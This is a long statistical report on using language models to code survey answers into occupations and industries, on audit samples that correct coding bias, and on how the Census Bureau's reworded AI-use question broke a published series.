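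In Zambia, interviewers for the labour force survey choose occupation and industry codes themselves. Rossow (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, code 1,059 answers from the 2023 survey. It beat the interviewers at most levels of detail, with an average gain of over eight percentage points, and could save up to 130 working days a year. In a later version of the paper (Rossow, 2025), a search first narrows down the possible codes and a language model then chooses among them. This method also did much better than the interviewers. Gains this large would almost certainly move some published series, but a thousand answers spread over hundreds of codes are too few to identify which ones.

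An earlier British trial found smaller gains. The ONS Data Science Campus' *ClassifAI* combined a search with Google's Gemini-Pro to assign industry codes to survey answers from October 2023 to March 2024, and improved accuracy only marginally. Its successor, Survey Assist, also asks respondents for more detail.

### Models that a supplier can change

ONS's *Survey Assist*, an official record from October 2025, lists the tool's model as Gemini 1.5 Flash, with a possible move to Gemini 2.0. Google runs the model on its own computers and can update or withdraw it. ONS plans to run a fixed set of hand-coded answers through the tool regularly and whenever the model changes. It also plans to check whether the old and new versions give nearly the same result for the same answer. The second check is more useful for a published series, provided ONS compares the totals for each code.

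A fixed test set becomes outdated as people's jobs change, so an update's effect on last year's answers may differ from its effect on this month's. To measure the current effect, ONS would need to code new answers with both versions, which it can do only while Google still offers the old one. As an example of how quickly a supplier can end access, De Boom and Reusens cite Twitter, which withdrew its existing data service after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. The replacement cost more than $40,000 a month for any serious use.

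Insee is less exposed to this. It ran open models on its own computers, so it can run exactly the same ones again. It used them only once, to prepare training data, and a different classifier codes new companies, so the language models can't change a monthly figure unless Insee retrains on new labels. Open software can also be discontinued. The developers of fastText stopped maintaining it in March 2024, and Insee moved to a similar model of its own in 2025. Insee could choose when to switch, and the old program still runs.

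### Models that ask the questions

Survey Assist is meant for ONS's new online survey, the Transformed Labour Force Survey. If someone gives "primary school" as their industry, the tool can assign a code directly. If they write only "school", a language model writes follow-up questions (one open and one closed in the current prototype) and uses the replies to pick a code. The tool handles only industries so far, with occupations to follow. ONS planned to test it on a few dozen people in person and then on thousands of volunteers online. Once the tool is in use, no clerk will review its questions or codes.

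*SOCbot* (2026), a working paper from the British research programme Survey Futures, describes a similar tool for occupations. The tool asks about tasks or qualifications when a job title is too vague, and it agrees with human coders about as well as trained coders agree with each other.

Follow-up questions can cause a mode effect. They should help with answers that nobody could code well before, but an office can't recode last year's answers to match because those respondents weren't asked the extra questions. A model update could also change the wording or the options that people see in a closed question. People tend to accept a suggested answer, so an industry could appear to shrink only because the model stopped listing it.

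ONS can measure part of the effect from its own records. In testing, Survey Assist shows both the final code and the code it would have assigned without the follow-up, and ONS will probably flag which codes came from follow-ups. If ONS kept both codes for every respondent, it could publish an industry series based on first answers only, at least for a few years. SOCbot can also run on existing answers without asking anything. The series based on first answers might still drift if people who take part in several rounds learn to expect a follow-up and write less at first.

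ONS would need a parallel run to measure how a model update changes the answers. Over one quarter, the computer could assign respondents at random to the old or new version, which would cost much less than the separate survey that the US ran in 1993. ONS has also used its coded answers to build simulated respondents for testing, but these can't show how real people will react to a question.

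## A proposed safeguard: a permanent sample coded by people

Insee's staff regularly hand-code a batch of new company registrations, and CépiDc had people code about 47,000 randomly chosen death certificates from 2023. An office can use samples like these to measure a model's accuracy and to correct the figures it publishes, and researchers have proposed methods for doing so permanently. Each period, the office would draw a random sample of the records its model has coded, and people would recode the sample without seeing the model's answers. The office would then adjust the model's total by the average difference between the two sets of codes.

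### The correction and its margin of error

For a single category, such as gardeners, give each record a 1 if the coder puts it in the category and a 0 if not. The corrected figure is:

> corrected share = model's share of all records + average of (human code − model code) in the audit sample

Suppose the model codes a million records and puts 5.7% of them in the category. People then recode a random 10,000 of these records. The model had put 570 of the 10,000 in the category and people put 500, so the average difference is −70 in 10,000, or −0.7 percentage points. Adding this to the model's 5.7% gives a corrected share of 5.0%.

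The margin of error depends on how often the two disagree:

> standard error = √(variance of the differences / number of audited records)

The better gardener coder from the start of the report finds 95% of gardeners and correctly leaves out 99% of everyone else. In the sample it misses 25 gardeners and wrongly adds 95 other people, so 1.2% of the records have a difference of +1 or −1. The variance is 0.012 − 0.007², or about 0.01195, and the standard error is 0.11 points, for a 95% margin of about ±0.2 points. If the office used only the human codes from this sample, the variance would be 0.05 × 0.95 and the margin would be ±0.4 points. People would have to code nearly 40,000 records to match the corrected figure's precision.

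For example, the Dutch cybercrime sample contained 1,718 of about 980,000 police reports, and people marked 9.8% of the sample as cyber-related. The human codes alone give a margin of about ±1.4 points. By the same formula, correcting the basic model's share would reduce the margin to ±0.9 points, and correcting the retrained model's share would reduce it to ±1.0. Switching models without a correction would have raised the published share by 1.4 points. The correction would make both models estimate the same share.

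But a correction can also make a good figure worse. The basic model's share was only 0.12 points too low in the sample, far less than the uncertainty a correction would add. Scholtus and van Delden warn that the precision of the corrected figure depends on the audit sample, which may be very small.

### Other ways to use the same sample

*Comparing Correction Methods to Reduce Misclassification Bias* (Kloos, Meertens and colleagues, 2021) compared five estimates of a category's share. One test used a deliberately weak coder, with 70% sensitivity and 60% specificity. The category held half of 300,000 records, and people had coded 1,000.

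| Method | Average error (points) | Typical error including chance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human codes alone | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Model's share, uncorrected | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Model's share minus its estimated bias | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Solving for the true share from sensitivity and specificity | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Calibration | 0.0 | 1.5 |

Subtracting the estimated bias works poorly because the estimate is based on the model's own share, which is already wrong. The Andorran antibody survey instead solved for the true share. That method is right on average, but it divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is only 0.3 here, so any chance error in the rates more than triples.

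Calibration uses the audit sample to estimate what share of the records in each of the model's groups belong in the category. In the gardener sample, people agreed with 475 of the 570 records the model coded as gardeners and found 25 more gardeners among the other 9,430. Applying these rates to the full million gives 47,500 + 2,500 = 50,000 gardeners, or 5.0% again, with a slightly smaller margin of error than the simple correction.

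For the weak coder, the simple correction would have a standard error of 1.9 points, larger than if the model were ignored. Calibration protects against this by giving a poor model little influence. Kloos and colleagues conclude that calibration is the best choice in most applications, provided the audit sample comes from the same population as the records.

### One formula, found twice

The idea is much older than machine learning in statistical offices. In 1970 Tenenbein described a design in which every record gets a cheap, imperfect measurement and a random sample also gets the true one. In 2015 the Dutch statisticians Burger, van Delden and Scholtus derived formulas for how coding errors affect a count. In 2017 Statistics Netherlands proposed a news article on Meertens's first successful results using machine learning to estimate cross-border internet purchases. Meertens recalls that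 the director-general objected that the draft was "suggesting impeccability", since there must be some measurement error. Meertens then found that misclassified records biased the totals, and turned to van Delden and Scholtus.

Their group later studied statistics other than simple shares. Scholtus, van Delden and Burger (2019) studied growth rates in *Evaluating the accuracy of growth rates in the presence of classification errors*. Li, Scholtus and van Delden studied figures for subgroups, such as average income by level of education, in *A method for estimating the effect of classification errors on statistics*.

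Machine learning researchers arrived at the same correction separately. In 2023 Angelopoulos and colleagues published prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method for combining many model predictions with a few human labels. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that, for an average or a share, PPI's formula is identical to one that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published for surveys in 1976. A later version, PPI++, reduces the model's influence when its predictions are poor, and also matches an older survey method. For a yes-or-no code, PPI++ gives the same result as calibration.

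The newer method, PPI, can correct medians and regression results as well as averages, which would help researchers who analyse an office's records. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes a version in which a model predicts answers for everyone in a large file, including people nobody has interviewed, and a real survey supplies the correction. This version includes survey weights, which a statistical office would also need.

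The correction is valid even with a bad model, which only widens the margin of error. Sanguiao-Sande and Zhang explain in *Audit sampling inference for official survey statistics* that an audit's validity comes from selecting records at random, not from the model. An audit of records that were easy to find, or that a reviewer thought looked doubtful, has no such guarantee unless the office knows each record's chance of selection.

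### Why last year's correction fails

Coding a new sample every period is expensive, so an office may want to measure the model's errors once and reuse the result. Meertens and colleagues tested this for the case where the category's true share changes but the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Suppose the true share of gardeners rises from 5% to 6%. The model now measures 6.64%. Calibration with last year's rates gives 5.78%, which misses more than a fifth of the increase. Those rates are right only if gardeners are as common as they were last year. The simple correction gives 5.94%. Solving for the true share gives exactly 6%, because it uses only the two rates that have stayed the same.

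Meertens and colleagues prove that if neither sensitivity nor specificity exceeds 90%, calibration with an old sample misses at least 36% of any change in the true share. A larger old sample does not fix this. They advise against calibrating a time series unless people code new records in each period. With old sensitivity and specificity rates, solving for the true share is usually safer than calibration, as long as the model is fairly accurate.

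Even that method fails when the mix of records changes, because specificity is an average over many kinds of people. Suppose 20,000 of the million records belong to nursery workers, and the model codes 40% of them as gardeners, which accounts for 8,000 of its 9,500 false additions. If nursery workers increase to 30,000 while gardeners stay at 50,000, the model's share rises from 5.7% to 6.1%. With last year's rates, all three methods put the true share at 5.3% or 5.4%, which is a false rise of about 7% or 8%. Only a new sample would show that the model now wrongly adds about 13,500 people.

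Pooling the samples from several years can also leave a false trend uncorrected. In the gardener example, the old coder measured 4.95% and the new one 5.7%, while the true share stayed at 5%. If the office averages the errors of the two years and applies the same correction of about −0.3 points to both, the false jump of 0.75 points remains. Mozer proves the same result for experiments in which a model scores two groups. A single pooled correction cancels out of the difference between the groups, so extra human coding can't remove the error.

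The office therefore needs a separate correction for each period, or at least for each version of the model. This makes the series noisier. With 10,000 audited records a year, the year-to-year change in the gardeners' share has a margin of error of about ±0.3 points, even if the true share is constant. The office could reduce the noise by pooling all the months in which the same version ran, but it would then have to keep checking for drift within those months.

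Mozer points out that a supplier's unannounced update can also make the correction wrong, because the audited records and the rest may have been coded by different versions of the model with different errors. The office should compare the human codes with the codes it stored when it processed the records. If it runs the sample through the model again a month later, it may measure the errors of a version that coded none of the published data.

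### How many records it takes to find a small shift

Suppose an old and a new coder process the same records, and switching to the new one moves 0.5% of all records out of a category and about 0.5% into it. The office wants to detect a net shift of 0.1 percentage points, which for gardeners would be a false change of 2%.

Count each record as +1 if it enters the category, −1 if it leaves and 0 otherwise. The coders disagree on 1% of records, so the variance is about 0.01, and the standard error of the average over *n* records is 0.1/√*n*. By the usual test, an estimated shift is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The office also wants an 80% chance of finding a shift that is really there, which statisticians call 80% power. An estimate has an 80% chance of landing no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value, so the true shift has to be 1.96 + 0.84 =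 2.8 standard errors:

> 0.001 = 2.8 × 0.1/√*n*, so √*n* = 280 and *n* = 78,400

For other cases, the formula is:

> records needed ≈ 7.84 × share of records on which the coders disagree / shift²

Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many records, so large breaks need far fewer. The new gardener coder is 0.7 points too high and disagrees with people on 1.2% of records, so about 1,900 audited records would usually be enough to detect the error. Researchers are also developing sample-size methods specifically for PPI, as in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

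Coding 78,400 records takes about 1,300 hours at Insee's rate of a minute a record, and about 6,500 hours at the five minutes Measure estimated for US injury reports. If both coders are programs, the office can run both on every record and get the exact shift for that period without sampling. It needs the large sample when one of the coders is human, as was the case when France and the United States handed over part of their coding to models.

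To tell whether a model's net error has changed by 0.1 points between two years, the office has to compare two separate audits. If people and the model disagree on 1% of records, each audit needs about 157,000 records. An office that audits 10,000 a year would miss most slow drift in any one year, but could detect an error that kept growing.

Checking every category at once is harder still, because with 412 occupations and the usual threshold, about 20 would show a significant shift by chance each period. A threshold strict enough to prevent most of these false alarms would nearly triple the number of records needed.

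An audit may find no errors because it is too small. Zhang (2019), in *Proxy expenditure weights for Consumer Price Index*, used a 2012 Norwegian household survey to check spending shares based on 0.8 million card transactions. Statistics Norway could use such shares to calculate a food price index for each age group. For the oldest group, the test found no sign of bias, with a *p*-value of 0.97. Zhang then compared the oldest group's survey answers with the youngest group's purchases, and the *p*-value was again 0.97. The test had missed a difference that Zhang knew was there, so Zhang developed a more sensitive test. An office could check its own audit the same way, by miscoding some records on purpose to see whether the audit detects the errors.

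### Reducing the cost

Coding ten thousand records takes between 170 and 830 hours at the two speeds above. This is feasible for an annual survey, since the US injury survey once needed more than 20,000 hours of coding a year, but much harder for a monthly series.

A better choice of records for people to code would reduce the margin of error. Mozer points to Neyman allocation, a rule from 1934 under which people code more records from the groups where errors vary most. The better coder is wrong on one in six of the records it codes as gardeners, but on only about one in 400 of the others. If people coded about 3,050 records from the first group and 6,950 from the second, the margin would fall from ±0.21 points to ±0.14 with the same amount of coding.

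Each audited record must then count for the number of records it represents, here about 19 for those the model coded as gardeners and 136 for everyone else. Datta and Polson (2025) show in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Inverse Probability Weighting* that this weighting fits directly into PPI. It also lets an office use records that went to people because of a low confidence score, as long as every record has some chance of selection. If the office never audits the model's most confident codes, it can't find the mistakes among them.

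An office can also save money by training the next model on the audited records, but it then needs other records to audit that model. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* describes a way around this that Spain's statistical office has tested. The office repeatedly trains a model on part of the sample, measures the errors on the rest and averages the results. In a simulation with a sample of 100, the estimate of the model's error was very unstable when each round held back only two records for testing, but usable with 20 or 30. This method takes more computing because the office has to train the model many times.

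### When the people are wrong

The correction moves the model's total towards the total people would have produced. If people tend to err in one direction, the corrected figure will be off in the same direction. This is often acceptable when measuring a trend, particularly if people coded the earlier years and made the same mistakes then.

Inconsistent human coders do less harm, but they widen the margin of error. If the people in the gardener audit miss 50 of the 500 gardeners and wrongly add 50 others, their total is still right. But if their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, they disagree with the model on about 214 records instead of 120, and the margin grows from ±0.2 to ±0.3 points. In the US injury test, pairs of experts chose the same code only about 70% of the time, so the effect could be large for detailed categories.

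The more serious problem is that human coding can drift. Training changes, experienced coders retire, and a new manual can make everyone stricter. If people start to leave out 5% of the gardeners they used to accept, the corrected share falls from 5.0% to 4.75% with no change in the model or the workforce. The audit would then create the kind of false trend it was meant to remove. An office can check for this by mixing unmarked records from earlier years into each new sample and comparing the new human codes with the old ones. It would need many of these records to detect a small drift, for the reasons above.

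People also need to code without seeing the model's suggestion. Suppose the reviewers in the gardener audit see it and accept half of the model's mistakes. They then count 535 gardeners instead of 500, and the corrected share is 5.35%. Because they disagree with the model on only 60 records, the margin shrinks to ±0.15 points, and the range no longer includes the true share. Ordinary review, in which staff see the model's code and confirm or change it, may well improve individual records, but it can't replace a blind audit.

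### Rare categories

An audit of 10,000 records would contain about ten from an occupation that accounts for one worker in a thousand. Suppose the model finds eight of the ten and wrongly adds five others, so its count is 30% too high. With only seven disagreements, the correction has a standard error of about 26% of the true count, so the corrected figure is hardly more reliable than the uncorrected one.

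For very small samples, extra assumptions can help. Meertens and colleagues estimated the turnover of webshops, which made up 7.5% of the companies in their data, with a method that restricts which values the unknown quantities can take. With 50 audited companies, it had considerably smaller errors than similar methods without the restrictions. With 2,000, all the methods did equally well and far better than no correction.

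Records wrongly added to a rare category are fairly easy to find, because an office can have people code every record the model puts there. For the occupation above, that would be 1,300 records in a file of a million. The 200 records the model missed are harder to find because they are scattered among almost a million others. The office can look for them among records where the category was the model's second choice, much as CépiDc did for homicide, tuberculosis and drug dependence, but it also needs a random sample of the rest to estimate how many it has still missed. For many of the 412 British occupations, an office would probably have to pool several years or publish only broader groups.

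### What quality frameworks ask for

UNECE's 2021 guide includes a quality framework meant mainly to help offices choose an algorithm. The five criteria are accuracy, explainability, reproducibility, timeliness and cost effectiveness. A model can do well on all five when the office chooses it and still create a false trend two years later.

In Europe, Eurostat and the national offices follow the European Statistics Code of Practice, whose sixteen principles include measuring and documenting errors other than sampling error and keeping figures comparable over time. A coding model's net error falls under both, but the Code does not prescribe a method, so an office could report a model's accuracy on a test set and consider the requirements met.

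Allorant and Smith (2026), in *Algorithm-assisted inference and the future of official statistics*, argue that existing frameworks need more detail in five areas: documentation of training data, transparency about algorithms, validation, uncertainty and reproducibility. They recommend that offices evaluate a model over successive production cycles, not only once before launch. A permanent audit sample would give offices the data to do so.

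A useful rule would require offices to publish four numbers for each published category and model version: the model's uncorrected share, the correction, its margin of error, and the smallest shift the audit could reliably detect. Publishing the smallest detectable shift would keep an office from presenting a small audit as evidence that nothing had changed. Publishing the uncorrected share would let users see when a correction rather than the model had moved the series.

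## US business use of AI in 2025: a new question nearly doubles the figure

An audit sample catches coding errors, but a series can also break when an office changes the question it asks. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau reworded a question about AI, and the published share of American businesses using AI went from about 10% to 17.3%. Businesses answer yes, no or "do not know", so neither a model nor a human coder caused this break. But economists use this series to estimate AI's effects on jobs and productivity, so a false rise in it can distort their estimates.

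### The old wording and the new

The figure comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million employers outside farming, in six panels (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2025). The Bureau surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the form every 12 weeks for a year. Only 10% to 15% reply, according to Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

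In September 2023 the Bureau began asking businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", giving examples such as machine learning and voice recognition. At first 3.7% said yes (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The share had reached about 10% by early October 2025, when a government shutdown interrupted the figures.

On 17 November 2025 the Bureau replaced those words with "in any of its business functions" and kept the examples. The first result, for 3 to 16 November, was 17.3%, according to the table of Census figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

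The Bureau changed the question because firms that used AI for hiring, accounting or project management answered no in interviews. These firms had read the question correctly. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* explains that the original wording was about production, not simple tasks like drafting emails. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* adds that "goods and services" is vague for a software company, whose products are unlike a factory's goods. Ramp sells expense-management software and publishes its own, much higher figure for business AI adoption.

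### How much of the jump was real

About six weeks separate the last old figure from the first new one. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* reports a fitted trend for the old series that rises 4.4 points a year from August 2024, or about 0.5 points in six weeks. The new series rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, or just under a point every six weeks. So real growth probably explains between half a point and a point of the jump, and the change in wording explains the other six or more.

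Real growth could explain the whole increase only if adoption had sped up about 14-fold during the shutdown and then slowed again, because the new figures stayed between 17% and 19% until early March. The rewording added about as much to the published figure as the next eleven months of growth did.

The effect varied widely by industry. In a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) found that the measured share rose by 159% in manufacturing (7.5 percentage points) but by only 47% in professional services (10.6 percentage points). This makes sense because a law firm that drafts a contract with AI is producing its service, so it could already say yes to the old question, while a furniture maker that uses AI only for its advertising could not.

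The pattern by firm size changed too. Under the old wording, firms with one to four employees used AI more than most larger firms. Under the new wording, Allen found them clearly behind every size class above 20 employees. Anyone who joined the two series would conclude that the smallest firms had fallen behind within weeks.

There is no good way to join the old and new series. If use by the old definition was about 10.5% in mid-November, the new wording multiplied the figure by 1.65, or added 6.8 points. Goldschlag gives 4.6% for the start of 2024, which would become 7.6% with the multiplier and 11.4% with the flat addition. BLS faced the same choice after its 1994 redesign, but it had 20 months of overlapping data.

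### What a split sample would have measured

The Bureau announced the new wording on 3 December 2025 and began a separate series the next day, so nobody who reads its notes should mistake the jump for growth. But in its press release of 4 December, the Bureau mentioned new questions on AI without saying that the meaning of the main figure had changed.

The Bureau also dropped the old question. The Census Bureau's *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025), a request to the White House budget office, reports that two rounds of cognitive tests on a longer set of AI questions ended in June 2025. In such tests, researchers ask people how they understand a question. The tests can show that a wording is misleading, but they can't measure how much a new wording will change a national figure.

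A split sample can isolate the effect of the wording. For one or more rounds, the Bureau could have sent the old wording to a random half of the panel and the new wording to the other half. Both halves would have answered in the same fortnight, so real growth and the shutdown would have affected them equally, and the difference between their answers would have been the effect of the wording. Both halves would also have belonged to the same survey, which would have avoided the parallel survey effect that misled BLS about unemployment in 1993.

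Allen counts about 20,000 replies per round in late 2025. With 10,000 replies to each wording, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±0.9 points, ignoring the survey's weights. A single two-week round would have been plenty for the national figure. An industry with a twentieth of the replies would have a margin of about ±4 points, falling to under ±2 if the test ran for a full 12-week cycle. The Bureau could then have published a ratio for each large industry and repeated the test a year later to check whether the ratios still held.

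The main drawback would have been a noisier headline figure while the test ran, because each series would use only half the replies. The Bureau does not appear to have published any such test.

### "Super Intelligence"

The Bureau had to reword the question again within a year. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that since 19 October the Bureau has asked whether businesses use "Super Intelligence or SI", followed by the old name in brackets. The examples have also changed and now include generative tools for marketing, product design and coding.

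The share of businesses answering yes was 24.6% in the last round before the change and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. If the earlier trend had continued, those two figures would have been roughly 24.9% and 25.2%, so the shortfall is small enough to be due to chance. The new wording could still have had opposing effects, with the unfamiliar name reducing yes answers and the new examples, which match what offices now do with AI, increasing them.

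The share of businesses answering "do not know" may also have risen. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% gave this answer under the new wording, compared with Allen's figure of 10% to 11% for the end of 2025. Nobody has established that the new wording caused the rise, and it will be hard to do so without a split sample.

### From 9% to 78%

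Goldschlag's review for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, found estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 ranging from 9% to 78%. Estimates from surveys of workers also differ.

| Source | Who answers | Date | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey, old wording | Businesses | October 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | 10% |
| Census survey, new wording | Businesses | December 2025 | AI in any business function | 18% |
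| Gallup poll | Workers | 2025 | AI at work | 19% |
| Pew poll | Workers | 2025 | AI at work | 21% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers | November 2025 | Generative AI at work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | November 2025 | Any of seven AI technologies | 78% |
| Ramp | None (payment records of its customers) | February 2026 | Paying for AI | 48% |

The 78% is the share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI, though people often mistake it for the share of firms. Weighting by employment raises the figure because large firms use AI more, and firms with 250 or more employees have 56% of the jobs despite being 0.9% of American firms.

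Allen thinks that differences in who is sampled and whether firms or workers are counted probably explain most of the gaps between surveys. The Bureau's own data suggest that weighting plays a smaller role, at least between the two business surveys. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), who ran the Census survey's longer supplement on AI, found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. Weighting by employment therefore closes 14 of the 60 points between the Census figure and the executives' 78%.

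Part of the remaining 46 points comes from differences in what counts as AI. The executives' list included robotics and autonomous vehicles. Only 54% of the workforce was at firms that used language models to generate text.

The results may also depend on who fills in the form. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries, argues that the people answering the Census survey are often too junior to know what their firm uses. But even if every business that answered "do not know" in late 2025 had used AI, the Census figure would have risen only to about 29%. Junior staff could explain the rest of the difference only if many of them wrongly answered "no" instead of "do not know". Allen points out that executives may feel pressure to report that they use AI.

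Yotzov and colleagues are more critical of the consulting firm McKinsey's estimate that 88% of organisations use AI. McKinsey paid people to answer online, and in such surveys it is hard to tell whether a respondent is an executive.

### The European comparison

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes most of the gap between US worker and firm surveys to the old wording of the Census question. Worker surveys had found that 35% to 40% of Americans used AI on the job, while the Census survey found that 5% to 7% of firms used it. Several early papers took this to mean that AI was spreading slowly through businesses.

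The St. Louis Fed economists used the European Union's survey, which lists eight AI technologies and asks whether a firm uses any of them for any purpose. About 21% of the EU firms that use AI use it in production, fewer than use it for marketing and sales (35%) or for organising business processes (31%). Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. The economists applied this pattern to the 7% of American firms that reported using AI in production in early 2025, and predicted that 34% of all American firms used it for some purpose.

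Then the Bureau changed its question, and the new figure was 17%, half of what they had predicted from data that were already eight months old. The same method predicts 45% from the old question's 10% in October. They suggest that the European list of technologies reminds firms of uses that a single general question misses, and the Census supplements, which asked in more detail, did find higher rates.

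The prediction may also have failed because American firms read the old question more broadly than the economists did. If 10.5% of firms were using AI "in producing goods or services" in November and 17.3% were using it for anything, the first group was about 60% of the second. But Bonney and colleagues found that sales and marketing was the most common use among firms with AI, at 52%, and that production was among the least common. Many firms must therefore have said yes to the old question because of uses that the Bureau lists under something other than production. For example, a consultant who uses AI to write a client's strategy is producing a service, even if the Bureau lists that use under another category. If firms did read the question this way, the European ratio of five was wrong for the United States.

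The surveys all show AI use rising, but at different rates. The old Census figure for firms grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, while the figure for workers in the Real-Time Population Survey, which academics modelled on the Current Population Survey, grew by 31% in the year to November. In percentage points, however, the workers' figure rose more, by 9.7 compared with 3.9 for firms. Ramp's figure rose from 26% in January 2025 to 48% in February 2026, and FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts it above half by September. Ramp's customers are not typical businesses, though, and its figure can also change when it signs up a different kind of customer.

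### Judging AI's effects against a broken series

Suppose AI use rises by four percentage points in a year, and this makes productivity grow by an extra 0.4%, or 0.1% per point. If the Bureau rewords its question that year and the new wording adds another seven points to measured use, an economist who misses the break will divide 0.4% by 11 points and get about 0.04% per point, little more than a third of the true effect.

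Comparing industries doesn't avoid the problem. Manufacturing's measured use more than doubled when the question was reworded, so it would look like the industry where AI had spread fastest, and any slump or boom in factories that winter could be mistaken for an effect of AI. The safest course is to use data from only one side of November 2025, and to test whether the results change when data from October 2026 onward are excluded. This leaves fewer than eleven months of the broader series with unchanged wording, a short period in which to look for an effect on the economy.

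## AI and jobs: measuring the effect with occupations that models assign

Economists can study AI's effect on jobs without data on how many firms use it. They score each occupation by how much of its work AI could do, then check whether the high-scoring occupations are losing workers. This avoids the problem of survey wording, but the result then depends on how people's jobs were coded into occupations and how the occupations were scored, often by a language model.

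### From a job title to an employment trend

Suppose a company hires a "client support associate". Its payroll provider turns the title into an occupation code, perhaps customer service representative. Researchers look up that occupation's AI exposure score. Many studies use scores by Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate the tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves. A task gets full marks if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and half marks if the model would need extra software to do so. Researchers combine the task ratings into a score for each occupation, sort occupations into five groups by score, and track how many people work in each group.

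Changing the coder that assigns occupations can create a false effect of AI. Suppose an occupation with a high AI exposure score has 1,000,000 workers and a similar one with a low score has 300,000. A new coder moves 40,000 borderline people from the first to the second. The exposed occupation shrinks by 4% and the other grows by 13%, although nobody has lost or gained a job. An economist comparing the two would find employment in the exposed occupation 15% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as the other.

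### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known result of this kind comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. They used records from ADP, which runs payroll for employers of more than 26 million US workers, and followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed with ADP throughout. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in the other three groups. Older workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread job losses across the economy.

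ADP supplied the occupation codes. Its research team matched more than 7,000 standardised job titles to the 2010 edition of the US classification, also using job descriptions, industry and location. About 30% of workers have no job title in the records. The exposure scores use the 2018 edition, so the researchers had to convert between the two.

A fairly small coding break could produce a gap of this size. In November 2022 the two exposed groups held 57% of young workers, and the total number of young workers has since fallen by 2%. If nothing had really changed between the groups, recoding about 9% of the young people in exposed jobs to less exposed ones would be enough to produce the gap. Each person recoded widens the gap twice, by lowering the exposed count and raising the less exposed one. For comparison, Insee's two models gave different industry codes to about one company in eight,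 though many such disagreements would be between similar categories with similar scores.

The size of the result depended on how missing occupation codes were handled. In the main analysis, a worker without a code gets the last one on record or, if there is none, the next one. Young people's employment in the most exposed group is then 12% below its 2022 level. The fall is 8% if the gaps are left unfilled and 7% if they are filled only with past codes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the choice does not drive their findings, since less exposed jobs grew in all three versions.

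However, filling gaps with workers' later codes may exaggerate the fall. A worker without a code in November 2022 could acquire one at any time in the next three and a half years, but the data end in June 2026, so no later codes exist to fill that month's gaps. The method therefore adds people to the early counts and nobody to the last one, which lowers the trend. It would do the same in less exposed jobs, so it should change the gap between the groups by less.

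A stricter estimate, which compares groups of occupations within the same firm, changed more. The August 2025 version of the study found that young people's employment in the most exposed group had fallen by 11.7 log points, or about 11%. The researchers have since improved the table that links ADP's codes to the exposure scores, filled in missing codes and added eleven months of data. With the same rules for selecting firms, the estimated fall is now 5.3 log points, which could be due to chance. The simpler gap widened over the same months, so the extra data probably don't explain why the stricter estimate halved. The estimate for the second most exposed group hardly changed.

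The study's headline figure also changed measure between versions. Earlier versions led with within-firm declines of 13% and then 16%, while the new one leads with 19% on a simpler measure. On that simpler measure, the gap grew by four points across the versions, from 15% to 19%, rather than the six points a reader would get by comparing the headline figures.

### Could a coding break explain the gap?

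If ADP had changed the codes of existing employees, many people would appear to have switched occupation without leaving their firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in moves between exposure groups.

That check would miss a new coder that handled only new employees. Its effect would look like a fall in hiring for exposed jobs, which the researchers say caused the gap. But firms hire older people too, and employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. A coding break could therefore explain the gap only if it mainly affected the titles of junior jobs. That is possible, for instance if employers began to give trainees vaguer titles, but it is a much narrower explanation.

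The American Community Survey (ACS) allows a partial test because the Census Bureau codes people's own descriptions of their jobs without using ADP's table. The figures show, in percentage points, young people's employment growth between 2022 and 2024 in the most exposed group minus their growth in the least exposed group.

| Sector | ADP payroll records | ACS, full-time employees |
|---|---|---|
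| All sectors | −13.2 | −1.9 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

In professional, information and financial services, the results from two separate coders are almost the same, which is strong evidence that ADP's coding did not create the gap there. The overall figures disagree, mostly because of education, health and public administration. Part of that difference comes from a change in the survey's population weights, since counting respondents without weights reduces the +24.5 to +11.2.

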